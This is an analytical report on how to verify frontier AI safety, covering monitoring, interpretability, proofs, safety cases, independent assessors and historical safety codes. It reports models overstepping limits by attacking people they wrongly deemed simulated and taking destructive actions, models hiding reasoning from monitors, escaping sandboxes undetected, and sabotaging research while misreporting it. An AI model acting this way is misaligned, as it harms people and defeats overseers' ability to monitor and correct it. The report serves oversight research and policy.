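A model's belief that it is in a test doesn't excuse bad behaviour either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's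 reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that misjudges what is real during a test can make the same mistake in deployment.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary but can no longer be the main means of control. It would put more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and renewing their authorisation regularly.

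### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this reasoning and catch a harmful plan before the model carries it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in this method but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers' choices could easily make it stop working.

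Google did some of that damage by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that shortcuts the model mentioned fell by 61%, but those it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have thought the training was working. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

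Even without such mistakes, written reasoning is becoming less revealing. According to AISI measurements summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the same two abilities and concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

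AISI also tested a monitor that saw only what the agent did. In the least protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

These results weaken an argument that models are safe because they lack the skill to scheme. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a model could get round oversight and work out its own circumstances. A model that failed would very likely be incapable of scheming successfully in deployment. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion holds only while models keep failing. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, drew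 on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes results from an Anthropic test of whether models would continue sabotaging research. When Claude Mythos Preview did continue, its output failed to match its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. An assessor who saw only the output would often have been misled. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* points out that many newer models show outside researchers only a summary of the reasoning, so those researchers are usually in that position or close to it.

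### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is representing from the numbers it computes as it runs. They can sometimes find a pattern that corresponds to an idea such as "this is a test", then check whether it is active when the model makes a choice, without relying on what the model writes. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that internal readings indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive. Giving a model clearer rules won't help much if it is already aware that it is breaking them.

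Researchers can also alter a pattern inside a model to see what changes. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that some kinds of misbehaviour increased after the model's internal signs of test awareness were suppressed. Such experiments come closer to measuring how a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour than counting how often that suspicion appears.

But nobody has a complete list of the patterns in a large model, so finding no sign of deception may only mean that the researchers didn't recognise it. The labels they attach to patterns are interpretations, and for the 43% finding, another AI model did the scoring. Interpretability can support or undermine a conclusion from other tests, but it can't yet establish one by itself.

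### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover every case, while tests cover only some. In October, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem, had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first. By comparison, experts took 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of one operating system. A computer can check every step of Claude's proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

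Each proof covers a narrow property. The proof for a library used with RISC-V processors shows that certain test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several sequences of instructions at once, and a program with no memory errors may still give wrong answers.

Nobody can write a comparable proof that a model does not intend to deceive people. Programmers can define a memory error exactly by what a program does to the computer's memory. Deception depends on what the model takes to be true and what it is trying to make someone believe, and researchers can't translate those into conditions on the billions of numbers that make up the model. Proving that the program running the model has no bugs would not help, because the program could correctly run a deceptive model.

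Proof is more useful for the systems that contain a model than for the model itself. Engineers could prove that a network gateway forwards traffic only to addresses on an approved list, and the guarantee would hold whether or not the model treated the situation as a test. The proof would not stop someone from approving the wrong address. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, a misconfiguration had given the models internet access even though their instructions stated that they had none.

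*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach, which requires a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is accurate. For an AI system running a water treatment plant, the world model might describe flows and chemical reactions, and the specification might limit the chlorine concentration. For a general-purpose agent, the world model would have to describe people, markets and other computers.

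In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models accurate enough to turn those proofs into strong guarantees about the physical world. In one of his examples, proving that a machine that makes DNA to order will never produce anything harmful would require calculating a sequence's effects on the human body. Supporters expect AI to help build the missing models. The amount of work that proofs require used to be another serious objection to the programme, and the 123 libraries are good evidence that AI can reduce it, but they don't resolve Dickson's objection. For now the approach looks realistic for containers and industrial controllers with a limited range of actions.

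### The research agenda

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), which came out of an international meeting of researchers, divides the remaining work into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after deployment. It assumes that any single protection may fail, so it recommends several layers. It also argues that competing companies and countries have a common interest in some of this research and could share it without giving up an advantage.

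It is an agenda, so it doesn't set pass marks. Its most valuable item for someone writing a method is probably the science of measurement, which is part of risk assessment. A reliable way to estimate how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested would make every existing behavioural test more useful. Better training methods would not have that effect, because developers would still need to show that the training had worked.

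### What a method could require now

Some findings are firm enough to become requirements. If a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, the matching safeguards should apply, however few runs it took. Testers should report how many tasks the model solved honestly as well as how many it passed. Misbehaviour in a test should count against a model whatever the model believed about its situation. Anyone who claims a failure rate should state the number of independent trials behind it and how they would have detected a failure. Developers should also record and disclose any training that rewarded or penalised written reasoning. This takes little effort, and Google's accident is reason enough to require it.

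Other findings support provisional requirements that expire or come up for review with each new generation of models. A developer could use a low score on an ability test to justify lighter safeguards, but only with a safety margin and only until the model gains new tools. It could rely on monitoring the model's written reasoning if it first measured how much the model can do without writing anything down. A cap on cheating could also be a provisional requirement, provided an outside organisation kept the test scenarios private and developers ran them both with and without telling the model it was being tested. Developers could use readings from inside the model as an additional check.

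Current findings do not support requiring developers to prove that a model has no harmful intentions, or to show through behavioural tests alone that it will cause a catastrophe less than twice in 100 million opportunities. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) used the terms "unlikely" and "very unlikely" in its claims about hidden misalignment, and listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believed. A method that demanded more certainty than this would encourage developers to claim certainty they did not have.

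## How could a developer show that the method had been met?

To show that its model is within a published limit on risk, a developer needs results, such as a clean record from a monitor and a low score on a biology test, and an explanation of why those results, taken together, support that conclusion. Operators in several hazardous industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

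### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a top claim, for example that the crew of an oil platform can survive a fire on board. Its author divides the claim into sub-claims, such as that the alarms will wake everyone and that the crew can still reach the lifeboats, and keeps dividing until test results, calculations or inspection records can support each one. At every step the author must explain why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. The author also states the assumptions and lists the doubts that would defeat the argument if justified, which engineers call defeaters. Many engineers draw the argument as a tree. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one notation for such trees.

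A checklist records only whether the developer did certain things, such as installing a filter or hiring outside testers. Whoever wrote it decided, before seeing the model, that those measures would be enough, whereas the author of a safety case must defend that judgement for the particular model. Checklists are quicker to inspect and leave less room for clever argument, so they suit matters that engineers already understand well, such as whether credentials expire on time. A completed checklist can serve as evidence in the safety case.

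### Piper Alpha and the reviewer's job

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The practice became much better known after July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by Lord Cullen recommended that each operator show a regulator that its installations were safe, and regulations made this compulsory offshore in 1992. Britain extended the duty to railway operators in 1994, as it broke up the national rail company.

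The reviewer of a safety case has to look for hazards the author left out, ask whether the evidence would look much the same if the claim were false, and be willing to reject a bad argument even when its conclusion is true.

METR (2026) did the last of these in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence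 that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

### A small case about biological weapons

Suppose a company wants to claim that its model gives no material help to a novice making a biological weapon. Nobody could test the claim in that form. The company has to say which version of the model it means, who counts as a novice and how much help is material. With invented figures, the top claim might read: "While customers use version 4 through our website, it raises an untrained person's chance of success by no more than a tenth." Three sub-claims could support it:

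| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help from the model would multiply a novice's chance of success by no more than 5.4. | A laboratory trial of version 4 on harmless stand-in tasks | The tasks resemble the real ones. | A larger trial finds a bigger effect. |
| No more than 2.3% of novices who try can get that help past the filter. | 400 attacks on the filter by outside testers, all unsuccessful | The testers try as hard as a real attacker, who has only one account. | A novice opens new accounts after a suspension. |
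| Both claims stay true after release. | Weekly attacks, misuse reports and a retest after each update | The company notices a successful attack quickly. | A way past the filter circulates for weeks. |

The figure of 5.4 comes from assuming that the trial gave the same estimate as Hong and colleagues' trial of mid-2025 models, in which AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4. If a weapon took five such tasks in a row, each with an independent chance of success, full help would multiply a novice's chance of finishing by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. That adds 4.4 times the original chance, so to keep the average increase to a tenth, no more than 0.1 ÷ 4.4 of the novices, about 2.3%, could get full help. If the company suspends an account after three blocked requests, each novice has three tries, so the filter can miss about 1 request in 130. By the 3/*n* rule, about 400 attacks without a success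 would show this with 95% confidence.

A reviewer could then test the assumptions. If a novice can open four accounts, and so has twelve tries, the testers would need nearly 1,600 attacks without a miss instead of 400. The uncertainty in the laboratory trial matters much more. The plausible range in Hong and colleagues' trial ran up to a factor of 2.62 per task, which compounds to about 123 over five tasks (2.62⁵). At that level the filter could miss only about 1 request in 3,700, and the testers would need about 11,000 attacks without a miss. The first row is therefore the weakest part of the case, and the company would probably do better to pay for a larger trial than for more attacks on the filter.

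This arithmetic also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. But if one person finds wording that gets past the filter and posts it online, every novice who reads the post can use it. Even 11,000 failed attacks before release would not rule that out. The company would have to show how quickly it finds and closes such gaps, which is the reason for the third sub-claim.

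### What safety engineers object to

Researchers at AI companies, AISI and elsewhere have been adapting safety cases to frontier AI since 2024. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that these researchers use the term but omit much of the method.

Their main complaint is that the AI researchers start too late. The researchers test a finished model, fail to find dangerous behaviour and then argue that the model is safe to release. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and a test flight that doesn't crash is only part of the evidence. The equivalent decisions for AI include what to leave out of the training data and whether to build a model whose written reasoning is harder to follow.

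Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published example gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. Another proposal would give pre-training its own safety case, which makes it harder to see how a decision at one stage affects the next. Some researchers count only catastrophes, such as those costing billions of dollars, and Feakins and colleagues ask when a model with a badly specified goal would then become a hazard.

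They would begin with the hazards, as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does. The developer would remove each hazard if it could and otherwise reduce the risk. It would keep a hazard log, which records the hazards and who is dealing with each, and name a "risk owner" to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. They would also like standards bodies to set something like the safety integrity levels used in other industries, which set stricter requirements for safety functions that control greater risks. Their worked example covers weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers do not share. For each, they make separate arguments based on what the developer does during development, at deployment and afterwards.

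The complaint about timing is convincing, and at least one company now seems to accept it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation would be difficult.

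The imported methods are less certain to work. Feakins and colleagues concede that many of the quantitative ones may not work well for frontier AI. They also suggest using the British ALARP duty to handle existential catastrophe, which seems to have infinite severity however unlikely it is. But if the harm is infinite, the cost of another safeguard can never be grossly disproportionate to it, so the developer could never stop adding safeguards. Someone would still have to put a finite value on the harm.

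### Arguing towards a conclusion

The standard objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. The author already knows the conclusion and looks for evidence to support it, and a reviewer who reads a fluent argument may stop looking for what is missing. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has long argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe. British investigators found confirmation bias in the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks safety cases for frontier AI have bad "epistemic effects", and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence.

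Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly, which engineers call "paper safety". In a good case, they say, the developer identifies hazards first and gathers evidence about them throughout the system's development, so the argument can change the design. This defends the method, but a company that has spent heavily on a model and can't release it without an accepted case still has a strong incentive to produce paper safety.

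Having someone else write the opposing argument might help more. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the first frameworks for AI safety cases, suggested that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections are stronger reasons not to rely on a risk case alone than not to commission one as a check, especially from people whose pay doesn't depend on the release.

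### Assessors inside the companies

A reviewer who sees only what the company chose to submit will struggle to write that opposing argument. Testing the finished model from outside isn't enough either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Third-party assessors, the outside organisations that check developers' safety claims, have therefore asked to work inside the companies, and two companies began letting them in this autumn. Both had signed a White House accord promising outside auditors or evaluators.

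On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was receiving "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members, who can publish their findings without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies the team's equipment and workspace and can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

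A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a narrower task. The terms differ considerably:

| Assessor and company | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Six people with employee-like access | Its own reports, with any redactions Anthropic requires |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports. OpenAI can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
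| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, subject to redactions and possible delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | Results on released models only |
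| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers working inside the company | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves the staff Transluce sends.

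The ban on publishing results about internal models seems the most serious restriction. Apollo Research argued for working inside companies on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise before release, and the public will learn nothing from Transluce about a model at that stage. But the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board receives the full report.

Apollo Research faces a different limit. Under a rule quoted by Mowshowitz, it can publish what OpenAI's staff say in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and the logs don't show it, Apollo Research can report only that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and explain how that limits its conclusions.

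Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits, which it calls "meta-transparency", as essential. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed on 5 November that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers knew that much was missing, but they couldn't check whether the missing evidence supported the conclusions.

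Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee couldn't check METR's work either. It wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. Replying for the company on 4 December, White (2026) refused to supply the full report or the missing information because it could help other developers move faster. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote. Anthropic's worry is a reasonable ground for keeping the evidence from competitors, but it doesn't explain why a regulator with a duty of secrecy, or a second assessor, should not see it.

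### Criteria, competence and independence

Even an assessor with full access needs agreed criteria to compare a company's actions against, the competence to make the comparison, and enough independence to report an unwelcome result. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assurance firm complains that the White House accord defines neither who may assess a developer nor what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The gap she describes is real, although her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation.

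The criteria are the hardest to supply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" puts "the cart before the horse". Companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An assessor therefore has to invent the criteria during the audit. It is useful to know from a favourable report that capable people looked hard and were not alarmed, but another team might have set a different standard.

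Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which the developer states its safety claims and the assessor tries to verify or falsify them. Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI uses this approach. One of the four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and a single clear example would disprove it. If Apollo Research finds none, how well the claim is supported depends on how thorough the search was. The developer also has an incentive to choose claims it expects to survive, so someone else should at least be able to add others.

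When accountants have no agreed criteria for an overall verdict, they can do an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which they carry out specified checks and report what they found without giving an opinion on the whole. AI assessors could do the same for now. A reader would learn more from "We staged 300 violations and the monitor missed four" than from "the monitoring is adequate", and other assessors could repeat the check.

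Evaluators who are competent to assess a developer may not be independent of it. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but that neither skill qualifies someone to assess everything. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked at the companies that build them or know people who work there. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, and quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules that bind accountants, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

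Financial ties between evaluators and developers are the easier ones to remove. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which makes Goodfire's position more awkward. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using research centres that the American government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because their agreements restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers for money. It also proposes that different bodies set a standard and check whether it has been met. Under a June executive order, the director of the NSA, the signals intelligence agency, does both for the cyber abilities of frontier models, so nobody outside the agency is in a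 position to catch a mistake.

California has started to regulate AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that on 9 September the governor signed two laws that his office described as the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI. One sets criteria for designating verification organisations, and the other creates a register of auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits that the laws cover. A software trade association opposed both laws, partly because national and international auditing standards were still being developed. A register can exclude auditors who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest, but registered auditors will still need a standard for judging whether a model is safe enough.

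## Can a method be written before the science is settled?

Nobody yet knows how to verify that a highly capable AI system is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers and users intend. Some researchers conclude that a written method for building such systems would do more harm than good. Others reply that people have often written useful safety rules for things they did not fully understand.

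### Two arguments

The case against writing a code now has four steps:

1. A safety code records known ways of preventing failure.
2. Nobody knows how to align a highly capable system, or how to check that one is aligned.
3. A code for such systems would therefore certify something its writers cannot establish.
4. People would trust the certificate, and developers would build systems they might otherwise have held back.

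Scher, Abecassis and colleagues state the second step in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". They point out that developers haven't solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers. They expect the harder problems to appear only once systems are so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. On the fourth step, Ziosi and colleagues warn that even a safety case can create a false sense of safety, because it cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified.

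The case for writing one has fewer steps:

1. Other fields wrote useful codes before they had a full theory of how things failed.
2. A code can require caution, evidence and stopping without containing a solution.
3. A code could therefore reduce risk now, as long as nobody treats compliance as proof of safety.

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung also argue for starting early, because building a respected standards organisation takes years. They doubt that anyone could simply add standards after researchers had found the solutions. They also suggest that the standard itself could meet the proviso in the third step by forbidding a company to infer from completing a list of requirements that its system is safe.

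Someone who had written an earlier report on AI standards replied that standards are good at spreading the best existing practice to everyone else, but rarely influence the people at the front of a field. For frontier AI, those are the people who matter most.

The two camps largely agree that alignment is unsolved. In *We have no science of safe AI*, the Centre for Future Generations says there is no safe AI to aim for yet, but still asks policymakers to lead the creation of rigorous safety standards. These positions are consistent only if a code can be something other than a record of solutions. We can test that claim against history.

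### Boilers

Manufacturers started building high-pressure steam boilers before anyone properly understood how they failed. For decades, designers and operators learned mostly from accidents, as Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) describes. By 1890, about 100,000 steam boilers were in service in the United States, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). More than 2,000 boilers had exploded over the previous decade, an average of at least one in every 500 each year.

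In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* notes that in the nineteenth century no state had a legal code for boilers. ASME conceived a boiler code in 1911 and published it in 1915 as the 1914 edition. It had 114 small pages of rules for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers.

One of those rules set the highest pressure at which an owner could run a new boiler:

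P = (S × t × E) ÷ (R × 5)

Here *S* is the strength of the steel plate, *t* its thickness, *E* the strength of the seams as a fraction of the plate's, and *R* the boiler's inside radius. Suppose the plate breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch and is half an inch thick, the seams are 80% as strong as the plate, and the radius is 30 inches. The formula without the 5 gives a bursting pressure of about 733 pounds per square inch, and dividing by 5 gives a limit of about 147.

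The 5 is a margin for whatever the rest of the formula leaves out, such as corrosion or poor workmanship. Engineers did not need a complete theory of corrosion to use it, because they could see whether boilers built with that margin still exploded. With 200 explosions a year, they would soon notice a rule that halved the number, since chance alone would rarely change it by more than about 30. (How much difference safety codes have actually made is a separate question.)

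The boiler code therefore supports only a weak form of the first step in the case for codifying. Its writers lacked a full theory, but they had seen thousands of failures and knew a good deal about what worked, even where they didn't know why.

### Recombinant DNA

The American guidelines on recombinant DNA are a harder test, because their writers had no accidents to learn from. In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one species into another, usually into bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally make a harmless bacterium cause a highly infectious disease. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and the following February about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether and how to resume them.

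In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) urged caution because they had found the hazards extremely difficult to evaluate. They still recommended that most of the work go ahead, behind barriers that matched the estimated risk and were stricter at first than they might need to be later. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk, which they called "interim assignments". They also listed experiments that nobody should do with the equipment then available, including copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

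The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Those of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
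| P3 | Air flowing inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets, with scientists working through built-in gloves |

The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. Scientists used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, for the lowest level. For the higher levels, they used weakened versions that, for example, needed nutrients scarce in nature and died in sunlight. NIH wanted data on how well these versions survived. Each type of experiment had a minimum level of both physical and biological containment, so a dangerous organism would have to escape the laboratory and then survive outside it.

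NIH began to relax the rules within three years. At a workshop in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. After publishing its proposals and holding a public hearing, NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments in December 1978 and exempted some. It also created a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose one, NIH would publish it at least 30 days before an open meeting, an advisory committee would vote, and a named official would decide.

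*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) records further relaxations in 1980 and a July 1981 exemption for research using K-12, the host in about 80% of studies. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, had by then proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee declined, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

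By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms, and nobody had demonstrated any hazard. This doesn't show that the guidelines prevented a disaster, since there may have been none to prevent, and Johnson reports that the first version turned out to be unnecessarily strict. But the guidelines are strong evidence against the claim that a safety code can only record known ways of preventing failure. Their writers did not know whether the danger was real, and still produced rules that laboratories could follow and that NIH could loosen as it learned more. The writers were also leading scientists in the field, which makes the guidelines at least one exception to the rule that standards rarely influence the people at the front.

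### How much of this carries over to AI

Boiler engineers learned from failures that were frequent, obvious and local. Some failures of frontier AI also are. Agents cheat on tasks or attack systems they should have left alone, logs record what they did, and the damage so far has usually been limited. Such incidents led to the advice to restrict agents to approved network addresses, much as explosions led to boiler rules.

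Scher and colleagues fear a different kind of failure. A system might behave well until people could no longer stop it. There would then be no earlier failures to count, and perhaps no chance to revise the rules afterwards. If the yearly risk of such a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, nobody could tell from experience whether a new rule had halved or doubled it.

Boilers also changed slowly. ASME puts their typical working pressure at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890, so a safety margin that was adequate for one boiler was likely to be adequate for the next. A safety margin for AI models can become obsolete within a few months.

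Researchers could physically contain recombinant DNA, but developers can only partly contain frontier AI. They can seal off a model during training and testing, but they build models to sell to millions of people and connect to other software. In 1975 nobody had yet put recombinant DNA to practical use, so companies lost little by keeping it in the laboratory. AI agents have also found and used weaknesses in the environments meant to hold them, whereas bacteria don't look for ways out.

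Filtering training data is roughly analogous to biological containment, although further training may undo the effect. Evidence about the E. coli strain K-12 remained useful because the organism was the same in 1981 as in 1977, whereas evidence about one AI model may be of little use in judging its successor.

The biologists also had the advantage of having put off the experiments that worried them most before they wrote the rules, so they weren't trying to regulate work that was already moving quickly. AI developers could in principle have the same advantage.

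### Three kinds of unsolved problem

"The science isn't settled" covers several different difficulties. Ziosi and colleagues list 39 open problems in managing the risks of frontier AI and sort them into three kinds. In some, researchers have no scientific or technical consensus. In others, AI practice conflicts with established risk management. In the rest, people broadly agree on what to do but do it badly or not at all. A code could help with each kind to a different degree:

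| Kind of problem | Example | What a code could settle now | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scientific consensus | Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model permanently | Developers must not count the removal as permanent, and must test whether further training undoes it. | How to make the removal last |
| Conflict with established risk management | Combining several risks into one decision about a model | An unacceptable risk of any one kind is enough to block release. | How to compare deaths with, say, a loss of public trust |
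| Poor implementation | Making incident reports lead to repairs | Everyone uses the same definition, and each report names the repair and the person responsible. | Whether regulators can keep up with the reports |

The third example is the one a code could largely fix today. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response. A code could require a response without any new scientific discovery.

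A code could fix part of the second problem by making a choice. Risk managers in other fields sometimes accept an increase in one risk if they have reduced another by at least as much. Nobody has decided whether a developer may do this with a model that has become safer in biology and more dangerous in cybersecurity. The writers of a code could forbid this trade-off until someone shows how to compare the two risks.

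The first example needs research. Current techniques suppress dangerous knowledge in most situations, but a determined user can often bring it back with clever prompts or a little more training. A code can forbid developers from overstating what these techniques do, but it can't supply better ones.

Only about a fifth of the 39 problems are of the first kind. Nearly half are conflicts with established practice, and about a third are failures of implementation. These proportions suggest that a lot of useful writing could begin now, but they don't measure how dangerous each kind is. The first kind includes the problem of how to steer a system's behaviour towards safety at all, and a code that left this open could still permit a catastrophe even if it solved every reporting problem.

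### Agreement on practices

People sometimes cite broad expert agreement as a sign that the field is ready for a code. They often rely on a survey from spring 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). The researchers sent 92 experts a list of 50 proposed practices for companies trying to build human-level AI, and 51 replied. On average, 85% agreed with each practice. Agreement reached 98% for several, including outside audits of models and tests for dangerous abilities.

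The survey's designers suspected that agreement was high partly because the items were abstract, and that it would have been lower if the items had specified how to carry out each practice. They considered the abstractness a strength because others could work out the details later. The typical respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per item, which is enough time to approve of outside audits but not to decide what an auditor may see or publish.

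Employees of AI companies agreed more strongly than academics did, although they were the ones who would have had to change their conduct. They may have been more committed to safety, or they may have agreed because agreeing to an abstract sentence required very little of them. The items with the most opposition included avoiding sudden jumps in capability and treating model updates like new models, either of which could slow a company down.

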